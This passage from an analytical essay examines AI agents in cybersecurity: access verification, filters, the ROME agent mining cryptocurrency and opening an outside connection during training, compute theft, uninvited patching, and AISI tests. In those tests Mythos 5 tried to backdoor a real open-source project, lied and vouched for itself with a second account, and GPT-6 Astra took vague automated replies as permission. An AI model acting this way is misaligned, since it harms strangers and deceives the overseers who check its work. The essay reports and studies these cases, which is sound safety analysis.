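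OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan and a physical security key, and doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. If it turns someone down, its support staff can't overrule the decision or describe the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user reports passing the identity check and still being refused access, with no explanation from support. In another thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, a user in Saudi Arabia describes about ten failed attempts. Such posts don't show how common the problem is, but OpenAI has admitted that a verification fault led it to remove some individual members' access.

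Other applicants have had little difficulty. AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's filters blocked in the morning and whose application the company approved within three hours. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton reports a wait of a few days. AppSec Santa suggests that approval favours people with public work, such as conference talks or published vulnerabilities. An equally honest person who looks after a hospital's computers may have no such work to show.

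Waiting even a few days for approval is too long during an intrusion. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's clusters in less than a day, whereas Anthropic now aims to decide on requests for its lowest level of access within two days. At the time of the intrusion, Anthropic's programme covered Opus and Sonnet, according to its *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, so approval might not have helped with Fable. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn that approved users may still be refused. Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

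Verified accounts are also more valuable to steal, because an attacker who takes one over gets fewer refusals and sends requests that look more innocent than a stranger's. That value rises as the provider relaxes its filters for verified users.

A physical security key holds a secret that its owner cannot copy or type into a fake website, so a stolen password is not enough to log in. The key does not help if an attacker registered with a stolen identity or controls the computer after the owner has logged in.

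Software usually logs in with an API key, a string of characters that works for anyone who has it. Anthropic requires members at its lowest level to replace their API keys at least every seven days, and will stop allowing the keys at that level from 15 December 2026. It already requires members at higher levels to switch them off.

### The case for keeping the filters

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's head of AI policy, took the refusals at Hugging Face as evidence against the filters. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes his argument that there is "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue". Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that defenders in an emergency can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code, and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders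 the capabilities attackers already have. Hugging Face's business depends on open models, but the company stated in its disclosure that it was not presenting the episode as an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Sacks overstates his case, because GLM-5.2's success at reading a log doesn't show that it can find and exploit new flaws as well as the best commercial models can. Filtering a model is useful to the extent that the model is better at attacking than any unfiltered model an attacker can run. For Fable the difference may be large. Understanding AI reports that, without its safeguards, Fable has the same hacking ability as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic withheld from the general public in April 2026 because of that ability.

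The benefit of filters will shrink as open models improve. The operator behind the PaperCut attacks used a DeepSeek model, so American providers' filters on their own models could not have stopped the operator. Even so, a provider may not be free to drop its filters. Forlini reports that in June 2026 the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that someone had found a way around Fable's restrictions on hacking.

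Providers can let models explain past attacks while still blocking requests to write new ones. Explaining a past attack usually helps attackers less than writing a new one does, and it is often what defenders need most urgently. Anthropic's access levels partly follow this distinction, since the lowest includes malware analysis but not exploit development. If filters applied the same distinction to everyone, including people who have never applied for verification, a company in Hugging Face's position could get help immediately, and the filters would still block a stranger's request for a new exploit.

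## The ROME agent and the acquisition of computing power

Attackers and defenders both need computing power. Hugging Face's responders used it to analyze their logs with an open model, and the operator behind the PaperCut attacks used it to run hundreds of AI agents. Knowing only that an agent has acquired more processors therefore tells an observer little about its purpose. In a case that researchers published in December 2025, even the agent's developers did not clearly explain its purpose.

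### What the firewall detected

ROME is a language model that researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built to write software and do other tasks on a computer. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how they trained it partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and training strengthens behaviour that scores well. ROME made these attempts in sandboxes with restricted network access.

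Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to reach parts of the internal network and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn digital money by doing huge numbers of calculations. The researchers first suspected an outside break-in or badly configured network rules. A break-in was plausible because criminals often mine cryptocurrency on hijacked machines.

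But the violations recurred across several training runs, with no clear pattern in their timing. The researchers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the model was running code. The logs showed that the model had issued the commands itself. It had diverted graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in training AI models) to cryptocurrency mining. It had also opened a connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which can let an outsider bypass a firewall. Neither action was requested in the task prompts or needed to complete the tasks.

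### What the model was trying to do

The researchers call these actions "instrumental side effects" of using tools during reinforcement learning. The phrase is ambiguous, because an instrumental action is a step towards some goal, but a side effect need not serve one. Their account of the incident omits how many processors the model diverted, for how long, and any reasoning that would explain why.

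Press reports interpreted the case in different ways. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked it to safety researchers' warnings that powerful AIs will share certain "convergent instrumental goals" whatever their overall mission. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a side effect of training, not a conscious decision. Both relied on the researchers' paper. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reported that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment.

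Commenters on a forum post, *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, objected that nobody had confirmed the claim in its title or shown that the model acted for instrumental reasons. They mentioned the alternative that an outside hacker used prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the model read. The timing evidence does not rule this out. If the model had followed instructions hidden in a file, the logs would still show it issuing the commands, and the task prompts would still contain no request to mine. If the coins were going to a known criminal's account, that would suggest a hijacking, but the researchers do not identify the receiving account.

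The model may also have had no further purpose in acquiring computing power. Reinforcement learning that scores a whole attempt at once can strengthen a useless step that happened to be part of a successful attempt. An agent can also come to value a resource for its own sake. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent came to value the keys as well, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests.

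Nothing in the published account shows that ROME was protecting itself or anyone else, or preparing an attack. OpenAI's agents had written that they lacked permission to enter Hugging Face's systems, but there is no comparable evidence that ROME understood whose processors it was using or that it was not supposed to use them for mining. It misused the processors, but whether it was hostile is unknown.

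### The argument that resources help with almost any goal

Even if ROME had wanted the computing power for some plan, acquiring it would be weak evidence of what the plan was. The thesis of instrumental convergence, best known from papers by Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), holds that some things are useful for a very wide range of final goals, meaning the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent that has been switched off cannot cure a disease or win a war, so it has a reason to keep running whichever of these is its goal. Resources such as money and computing power are also useful for a wide range of goals, and Bostrom concluded that many intelligent agents would probably pursue them.

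In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) formalises the idea. He represents ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, without favouring any outcome. Roughly, something is a convergent goal if an agent with random goals is more likely than not to have reason to pursue it. Suppose an agent can either accept outcome A now or choose later between B and C. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its favourite, so in two cases out of three it should keep B and C open. Acquiring extra computing power is often like keeping B and C open, because the agent can then do most of what it could do before and more.

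This puts the likelihood ratio of acquiring computing power near 1. A security-seeking agent may want it for monitoring, backups or a reserve, and a hostile one may want it for an attack. Suppose that 60% of hostile agents and 50% of security-seeking ones would acquire more if it were cheap. The ratio is then 1.2, and an observer who saw an agent acquire more should raise a 10% estimate of the chance that it is hostile to about 12%.

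### What the critics dispute

Thorstad argues that Bostrom's thesis combines two claims that need separate support: that resources would help agents achieve their goals, and that agents will pursue those resources. Thorstad has many uses for money, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An argument that AI threatens humanity's existence would have to establish that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control, and Thorstad finds that the leading arguments do not.

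Thorstad also doubts that training will produce agents that care so little about everything else. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question does not show what it would do during a long task with access to tools. The intrusion at Hugging Face is better evidence of how models behave in such tasks. Still, neither OpenAI's agents nor ROME came close to disempowering humanity, so these incidents do not refute his main argument.

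Another philosopher, Gallow, objects that randomly chosen desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and do not guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that the possibility of human override is a disadvantage to an agent whatever its goal. This argument does not rely on drawing goals at random, so Gallow's objection to that method does not apply. But the paper concedes that predicting what an agent will do requires knowing the size of an incentive as well as its direction.

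Tarsney defends part of the thesis, concluding that power is a convergent goal in a real sense. But he also concludes that we cannot always rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing its final goals. Mining, for example, might have brought ROME money, but it also led the researchers to retrain the model to avoid such behaviour. Whether mining was worthwhile depends on the model's final goals, if it had any. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which ROME did not have. He also assumes that agents maximise expected utility, meaning that they always choose whatever gives the best average result by their own standards. A language model still in training may not do this.

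These criticisms weaken the prediction that an agent will seek computing power, but they do not make acquiring it better evidence of hostility. If only 6% of hostile agents and 5% of security-seeking ones acquired it, the ratio would still be 1.2. But Thorstad's bank example suggests that an observer should look at how an agent acquires computing power. A person with his scruples accepts a salary but does not rob banks. If security-seeking agents have similar scruples more often than hostile ones do, stealing computing power is evidence of hostility even though wanting it is not.

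### How the same act can still be a threat

Acquiring computing power can still increase the harm an agent could do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent is hostile, and that it could do 10 units of harm if it were. The expected harm is 1 unit. The agent then acquires enough computing power to do 20 units of harm, using a method that hostile and security-seeking agents choose equally often. The chance that it is hostile stays at 10%, but the expected harm rises to 2 units.

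Computing power increases the possible harm largely because it lets an operator run more copies of an agent. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, far more than a small machine could have run at once. But doubling the number of processors need not double the harm. If a target has only one flaw, a second group of agents looking for it may add nothing. A few extra processors also matter less when the buyer is a cloud company that already has a vast stock of them.

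The observer would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.47 to lower the chance of hostility to 5% and return the expected harm to 1. Buying the computing power openly may not be strong enough evidence, since hostile agents can do that too. A spending limit is more dependable because it works whatever the agent wants. If the agent can afford only enough computing power to raise the possible harm from 10 to 11, the expected harm rises to just 1.1.

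### Buying, diverting and stealing

| | Bought openly within a budget | Diverted from another task | Stolen from a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent's principal approves the spending and the supplier agrees to the sale | The agent may use the machines, but not for this | None |
| Who pays | The principal, knowingly | The lender, usually unknowingly | The victim |
| Limit | The budget | What the lender made available | What the thief can find and keep |
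| Who can stop it | The principal or the supplier | The lender, after noticing the misuse | The victim, after noticing the theft |

Diversion is hard to detect because the agent is using machines it is allowed to use. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026), which studies how outsiders can trick agents into misusing resources, gives the example of an organisation's GPU. A project maintainer may have an agent test official code on it, while an outsider may persuade the same agent to train a personal model on it. The GPU is busy in both cases, so to tell them apart the organisation has to know who asked for the work and what it is for. The outsider does not need a password, because the agent does the work for them.

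Alibaba noticed the diversion because the firewall caught suspicious traffic, so a job that stayed inside the sandbox might have gone unnoticed. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) considers whether declaring a list of permitted outside computers in advance would have helped. The list could have exposed ROME's outside connection if the model had opened it through a tool that records destinations, but not if the model had opened it inside a direct command to the operating system. The list would also have missed the mining unless the model had used a recorded tool for it. The owner of the processors would therefore do better to measure their use independently of the agent's tools.

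Theft is easier to classify. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec captured an attack agent's full instructions with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the attackers sent the decoy these instructions, expecting a real model to follow them. The model was to work for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval, finding new targets, stealing databases and passwords, and installing cryptocurrency miners.

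The agent was therefore meant to steal computing power both to plan its attacks and to mine. It would plan using hijacked models and, as Infosecurity Magazine reports, mine on other victims' machines. Using other people's models also kept the operators anonymous and protected them from a provider's bans. The agent had tools for finding more exposed models and leaked keys, and TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* quotes Symantec's view that this made each compromise "capable of funding the next". An agent that can do this has no fixed budget, so the harm it could do may not stay at today's level.

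Symantec's decoy did not run any of the attack tools, so the instructions show what the operators intended but not how much they achieved. TechRadar notes that Symantec gave no number of successful compromises. Other sources offer better evidence of actual theft. Sysdig, another security company, observed an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool in June 2026. It cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed installations of Ollama, a program for running language models, so attackers have many potential targets. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, dealt with several thefts of access to models that year. Some victims ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a day, and the worst cases reached $1 million.

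These ways of acquiring computing power differ most clearly in whether the agent has permission. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 20% of hostile agents would steal computing power and only 1% of security-seeking ones would, perhaps because they had lost access to their own machines in an emergency. Theft would then have a likelihood ratio of 20 and raise a 10% chance of hostility to about 69%. Diversion is probably weaker evidence of hostility, because an agent can misunderstand what its principal allows. If 20% of hostile agents and 5% of security-seeking ones would divert computing power, the ratio would be 4 and the same 10% chance would rise to about 31%.

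Concealment is further evidence against an agent. A day after Symantec's decoy received the instructions, a different address sent it a disguised script for installing mining software. The script would have hidden the miner among a camera server's files and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, erased logs. An agent seeking security might keep its reserves secret from an attacker, but it has much less reason to hide them from the machines' owner.

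### What the computing power is for

Even theft does not show what the thief will do with the computing power. Google's researchers found that thieves resell access to models through underground shops called "LLM Mixers". The thief may want only money, while the buyer may want to launch an attack or to use an expensive model cheaply. An open purchase does not show later use either, because a supplier that has checked the customer's name and payment still does not know what the customer will run.

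Evidence of the intended use has to come from somewhere else, such as the operator's instructions. Google's researchers found such evidence on an exposed server belonging to an automated attack operation, where a note in a configuration file described the keys for the operation's language models as "for auto-exploitation". The instructions Symantec captured were just as clear. Observers will not often find such evidence, because both discoveries depended on attackers' mistakes.

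An owner can also monitor what the processors are used for. Mining is fairly easy to recognise, as the ROME case shows, but it only turns computing power into money, which is useful for almost any goal. Alibaba's researchers knew ROME had used the processors for mining, but they could not infer from this what goal the money would serve, or whether ROME was pursuing money at all.

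## Patching machines and code that belong to others

A patch is a change to a program that fixes a flaw in it. Installing one on your own machine is clearly defensive, because it removes a way in for attackers and threatens nobody else. The same patch is ambiguous on a stranger's machine. Someone who installs it without permission usually has to break in first, often through the flaw that the patch fixes, and then has the access an attacker would want. An attacker who has taken over a machine may also patch it to keep out rivals, whose malware might attract the owner's attention.

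Four cases show how much the details matter.

| | Welchia, 2003 | NOTROBIN, 2020 | FBI and Exchange servers, 2021 | FBI and PlugX, 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | The worm removed a rival worm, installed Microsoft's patch and restarted the machine | The program deleted other attackers' files and blocked new attacks | The FBI deleted attackers' web shells but left the flaws open | The FBI made the malware delete itself |
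| Who gave permission | Nobody | Nobody | A federal court | A federal court |
| What the owner heard | Nothing | Nothing | Notice from the FBI or an internet provider | Notice through an internet provider |
| What access remained | The worm kept running and spreading until 2004 | A secret key let the operator back in | None through the deleted web shells, but other malware could remain | None through the deleted malware |

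### Uninvited repairs

In August 2003, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) called Blaster infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched a month earlier. About a week later, a second worm, Welchia, began infecting machines through the same flaw. It removed Blaster, tried to download and install Microsoft's patch, restarted the machine and searched for others to infect. Its unknown author had programmed it to delete itself in 2004.

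This design is fairly good evidence that Welchia's author wanted to help. An attacker collecting hijacked machines has little use for a program that patches the vulnerability it used and then deletes itself. But Welchia produced so much traffic searching for new machines that it clogged the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps. Officials also blamed it for an outage in the State Department's system for checking visa applicants. The author could not test the worm on every network it would reach, or recall it once it caused trouble. An administrator who found it would first have noticed a break-in, an unexplained restart and a flood of traffic. Only someone who took the program apart could learn about the patch and the expiry date.

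NOTROBIN protected its hosts more effectively, but for a worse reason, since it also kept a backdoor for its operator. It ran on Citrix NetScaler devices, which many companies use to let staff connect from outside. The first public exploits for a serious flaw in these devices appeared on 10 January 2020. SecurityWeek reported that Citrix had published steps to reduce the danger but had not yet released a patch. *Vigilante Deploying Mitigation for Citrix NetScaler Vulnerability While Maintaining Backdoor* (Ballenthin and Madeley, 2020) describes an unidentified operator who broke in, removed other intruders' cryptocurrency miners and installed NOTROBIN. The program checked the device several times a second and deleted files that looked like new attacks. On one device that several attackers had already entered, it stopped more than a dozen further attempts in three days.

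However, NOTROBIN did not delete files that carried a secret key, so its operator could still use the flaw. Ballenthin and Madeley recovered nearly 100 different keys and never saw the same copy of the program at two of their clients. A rival or researcher who learned one key therefore could not use it to find the other devices. Ballenthin and Madeley believed the operator was quietly collecting access for a later campaign, though they had not seen anyone return to use it.

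A volunteer might also keep a way back in, to update the program or remove it. Suppose that half of the people who clean up strangers' devices are hostile, and that 90% of the hostile ones and 15% of the rest would keep a private key. Keeping a key then has a likelihood ratio of 6, which raises the probability that the operator is hostile from 50% to about 86%. The operator had also hidden NOTROBIN in a folder that seemed to belong to the device's own software. A volunteer who wanted the owner to know about the problem would have had no reason to do this.

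Uninvited patches can also mislead owners about whether their machines are secure. Warren and Hu (2020), in *A Second Look at CVE-2019-19781 (Citrix NetScaler / ADC)*, found 1,030 compromised Citrix servers in late January 2020. Owners had patched 54% of them, but a patch doesn't remove a backdoor an attacker has already installed. On other devices, intruders had deleted or renamed the vulnerable files, which made the devices seem patched although the intruders, and only they, could still get in. Some of these changes also removed functions the owner might have needed. Warren and Hu then found another way to exploit the flaw that worked even on devices intruders had "patched" this way. An owner who checked such a device for the flaw might have concluded that it was safe and stopped investigating.

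### Repairs that a court authorised

In early 2021, hackers exploited flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a program that runs organisations' email. On many servers they left web shells, small scripts that let an outsider send the server commands. Microsoft released patches on 2 March, but hundreds of servers in the United States still had web shells weeks later. On 9 April a federal court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete these web shells by sending commands through them. The FBI kept a copy of each as evidence. It didn't patch the servers or look for other malware. Afterwards it tried to tell the owners, by email from an official address or through their internet providers.

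PlugX is malware, and the US government attributes the version in this case to hackers working for the Chinese state. French police and the security company Sekoia had found a way to send infected machines PlugX's built-in command for deleting itself. Under nine warrants, the last of which expired in January 2025, the FBI used the command to remove PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks. The FBI had first tested the command to confirm that it did not affect a machine's legitimate functions or collect its contents.

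An Exchange administrator watching the logs could not have distinguished the FBI's command from a criminal's. In both cases an unknown party used a backdoor to delete a file, and criminals delete files to cover their tracks. Owners could tell the two apart only after the FBI had acted, using evidence from outside the machine: a warrant that the Justice Department made public and a notice from an agency they could call. A court authorized the deletion, but the owners did not consent and had no chance to refuse.

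The limits on these operations made them less dangerous, even to an owner who distrusted the FBI. Deleting one known file is unlikely to break anything, whereas installing a patch can stop an email server from working. The FBI therefore ran a much smaller risk of doing harm than Welchia's author did. It also chose to attempt less good, since the Exchange servers stayed open to the next attacker until their owners patched them.

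### Code contributions and what a reviewer sees

An AI agent can repair other people's software without entering their machines, by proposing a change to the code. Much software is open source, so anyone may read the code and suggest improvements. On GitHub, which hosts many open-source projects, people suggest changes by submitting pull requests. A maintainer, one of the people who run the project, reads the request and either merges the change into the program or rejects it.

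The maintainer's approval means little, though, if the maintainer hasn't understood the change. A pull request can fix one flaw while hiding a new one. This is a kind of supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches victims through a supplier whose software they trust. Honest and hostile pull requests look alike. A hostile contributor has reason to include a repair that works, so a working repair is weak evidence of honesty.

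A real example arose in July 2026 from a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks for practising attacks. It ran seven models on them, in 122 runs, and asked each agent to obtain a target such as protected data. The agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full ability. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the runs.

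In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. According to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026), the agent spent 34 hours on the attempt and submitted the code with a working bug fix. When a bystander publicly warned that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and used a second account to vouch for its own work. The maintainer rejected the submission, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

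The agent targeted the project because a keyword in the project's name matched the theme of the exercise, and because it wrongly inferred that a software update would carry its code into the simulated network. It had no malice toward the project, but as at Hugging Face, it was willing to exploit strangers to pass a test, which is enough to make it hostile in the sense used here. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it would have compromised the project's developers and anyone who later downloaded the program.

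Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. The difference may not reflect the models' general behaviour because, as The Hacker News points out, AISI did not establish that it had tested the two under matching conditions. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used.

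AISI's instructions may have contributed. OpenAI explains that the agents had permission to attack only the simulated networks, but nobody had told them how they could use the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond its task. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, because other agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed. From the maintainer's point of view, an unclear prompt also doesn't excuse the attack, because AISI could not have authorised an attack on someone else's project.

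### Asking the agent about its aims

A maintainer who suspects an AI contributor might ask it what the code is for. In the July incident, this produced a denial and a false endorsement. The agent's private reasoning was not much clearer. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes a passage in which the agent thought GitHub was probably "genuinely real", although it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise.

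In follow-up studies published in October 2026, AISI and Anthropic restarted the model from a record of its earlier work to see whether it would attack again. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. These replays started from a point in the transcript where Mythos 5 had already done much of the work, so 83% is not an estimate of how often it would attack in a fresh run.

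AISI edited the record to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express's *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. When the researchers asked whether going ahead would be harmful, the model often said it would, but attacked anyway when allowed to continue. It often justified the attack by wrongly concluding that its target was simulated, and never mistook a simulated target for a real one. AISI calls this motivated reasoning. Whatever the cause, if a model correctly says that an action would be harmful and then takes it, its answers are nearly worthless as evidence of what it will do.

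The maintainer did not have to settle any of this, because a pull request has no effect until someone accepts it. A maintainer can read the change first, ask for a smaller one, or test it on an isolated machine, whereas NOTROBIN was already running before its victims could examine it. Maintainers should refuse harmful code whether its author is a criminal, a confused agent or a careless volunteer.

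Reading the code also works better than judging the contributor. Suppose that one pull request in 1,000 is malicious, and that praise from an unfamiliar account accompanies 30% of malicious requests and 3% of honest ones. Such praise raises the chance of malice about tenfold, but only to about 1%, so if a maintainer refused every request that came with it, about 99 in 100 of those refused would be honest. But careful reading takes time, and an agent can submit changes much faster than volunteers can check them. AISI warns that in several of its cases the attack failed only because of human vigilance.

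### GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulation

AISI then built a simulation in which agents could attempt the same kind of attack without reaching real systems. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which AISI tested before its public release, completed an attack on software outside the scope of its test in 29.2% of runs. The figure was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the filters meant to block such attacks. Astra still attacked occasionally after AISI changed the instructions to limit the test explicitly to a list of local systems.

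Astra often asked for permission first, which the other two models never did. It received an automated reply saying to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking permission is a much weaker sign of good intent when the agent asks someone other than the target's owner and accepts a vague answer as a yes. If security-seeking agents always asked and hostile ones asked half the time, seeing an agent ask would halve the odds that it was hostile. An observer would learn more from what the agent did if the answer was no.

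OpenAI's own results are more favourable to Astra. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports OpenAI's claim that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that Astra is much less likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised transactions or get around controls in realistic browsing and office tasks. Both sets of results could be accurate, since a model may respect limits in office work and ignore them in a hacking test. A good record in one setting is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in the other.

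AISI's main reservation is that the models may have noticed they were in a simulation and changed their behaviour. Astra might attack real projects less often than 29.2% of the time if it takes real attacks more seriously, or more often if it behaved better in the simulation because it suspected a test. The July incident shows that real targets do not deter every model, but it involved different models and a different task.

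### Whether defenders should build agents that can attack

All these agents could exploit flaws, and one response is to keep that ability out of AI models as far as possible. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders should deliberately build the ability.

Zhuo and colleagues argue that AI agents could make it profitable to tailor attacks to thousands of small targets. Tailoring an attack to one system has required scarce experts, so attackers have concentrated on a few valuable targets or used generic tools on many. With agents, an attacker could profit even if most attempts failed. If an attempt costs $1 and one in 1,000 earns $5,000, the attacker spends $1,000 to make $5,000. The researchers also argue that safeguards inside AI models won't prevent this, because criminals can retrain an open-weight model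 until it stops refusing. They conclude that defenders need agents that exploit flaws in the defenders' own systems, because a list of flaws doesn't show which ones attackers are likely to use or how.

They propose better tests that cover every stage of an attack. They also propose training agents to find flaws in real software. These agents would work only in audited cyber ranges, and developers would use the agents' findings to train other agents that can only defend.

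Some later evidence supports them. AISI found in 2026 that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so restrictions on the closed models delay attackers by months. Attacks have also become cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a well-protected simulated network in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for the newer model. But the network had no staff or AI responders defending it, and a mistake in its configuration gave the models a better start than AISI intended.

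Offensive research can also show whether a patch works. Warren and Hu built their own exploit for a flaw in Citrix devices, which let them discover that intruders' patches for it could be bypassed. An owner who only checked for the vulnerable files would have missed this.

Zhuo and colleagues' case against safeguards also counts against their proposal. They argue that access controls fail because even restricted models leak or get copied. An agent trained to attack could leak in the same way, giving attackers a tool that defenders had built. The proposal makes sense only if such an agent helps defenders more before a leak than it helps attackers afterwards, or if attackers would soon have had an equally good one anyway. The second condition is plausible for general models, given the gap of four to seven months, but a specialised agent might be further ahead.

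Cyber ranges have also been unreliable barriers. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and AISI's agents acted against real people from a range deliberately connected to the internet. Neither case shows that a range can't contain such agents, and AISI is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. But the proposal would rely on precautions that two capable organisations failed to take in time.

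A third objection is that many defenders need something simpler than an agent that finds new flaws. Slayton points out that most successful state intrusions exploit known flaws, so an organisation that is months behind with its patches gains little from finding new ones.

Even if Zhuo and colleagues are right, their argument covers only attacks on systems the defender controls. Using a hacking agent on a stranger's server would be far better evidence of hostility than having one, as is true of password-guessing programs, and the case for building these agents doesn't require using them that way.

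### Telling the owner

Someone who finds a flaw in another party's system can usually report it privately to the owner or the software's maker. The owner then has time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it, and the finder doesn't have to touch the system. The owner can test the patch and choose when to install it, and doesn't have to wonder what else the finder changed.

Disclosure is also good evidence of defensive intent, because a hostile agent that warns the owner can usually no longer exploit the flaw. Suppose 60% of security-seeking finders and 5% of hostile ones would report a flaw privately. A report would then lower a 10% chance that the finder is hostile to about 1%. A hostile agent could still report one flaw to gain trust and keep another. A false warning can also be an attack if it persuades the owner to install something. An honest finder can reduce this doubt by sending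 only information the owner can check and leaving the owner to get the patch from the maker.

Defenders can find out whom to warn without breaking into anyone's device. In 2023, attackers left backdoors on about 2,000 Citrix NetScaler devices. NCC Group's *Approximately 2000 Citrix NetScalers backdoored in mass exploitation campaign* describes how the company and its Dutch subsidiary Fox-IT could recognise a backdoored device from outside, because it answered a web request slightly differently from a normal device. The two companies shared scan data with the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, which warns owners, and also informed their own customers. Such a warning has to mention the backdoor as well as the patch, because the owner may otherwise patch a device that an intruder already controls, as some owners did in 2020.

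Disclosure can be too slow when attackers already know the flaw. In January 2020, Ballenthin and Madeley found NOTROBIN on a device two days after the first public exploits appeared, although Citrix had already published its protective steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises dealing with vulnerabilities "within hours, not days". The PaperCut attacker claimed a first victim within four hours. Some owners can't be reached at all. Anthropic couldn't reach one of the three organisations its models had broken into.

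Getting a court order is no faster. The FBI received its Exchange warrant more than five weeks after Microsoft released the patches. An internet provider might disconnect a vulnerable machine sooner, but the owner would lose the use of it, which is also the drawback of isolating a suspect agent.

Permission given in advance is quicker. Automatic updates already work this way, because the owner agrees once and the software's maker can then patch the machine whenever necessary. An owner could give an AI agent similar permission, limited to listed machines and to patches cryptographically signed by the maker, with a record of every change. One risk, which the Mythos 5 agent was counting on, is that an attacker who gets malicious code into a trusted update reaches every machine that accepts it.

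The remaining machines belong to owners who never agreed to anything and don't answer during an attack. An agent that patches such a machine can make its action less alarming if it changes only one thing, keeps no access, and leaves a note explaining how to undo the change. But the owner can't easily verify that no access remains, and an attacker could leave the same note. A prudent owner would still have to replace the passwords and perhaps rebuild the machine, just as after a hostile intrusion. Patching without permission is therefore worthwhile only if the attack it prevents would harm the owner considerably more than this recovery work would.

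## Isolating or shutting down a suspect agent

An organisation that suspects an AI agent on its network can restrict the agent or shut it down before knowing whether the suspicion is correct. Security teams call this containment. Attackers also restrict or shut down agents that guard a network, because those agents obstruct them. When someone cuts an agent's connection, the agent has no information about who did it or why, and its owner may at first have none either.

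### Forms of containment

The table lists the main forms, from the mildest to the most severe.

| Form | What the suspect loses | Whether anyone can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Closer watching | Privacy | Nothing to restore, though the watchers keep what they have learned |
| Cutting network access | Contact with other machines | Yes, often within minutes, but missed deadlines stay missed |
| Revoking credentials | The use of accounts and services | Yes, but each service has to issue new credentials |
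| Pausing | All activity | Yes, if someone saved its memory and unfinished work |
| Deleting | Its memory, instructions and work | Only from a backup |

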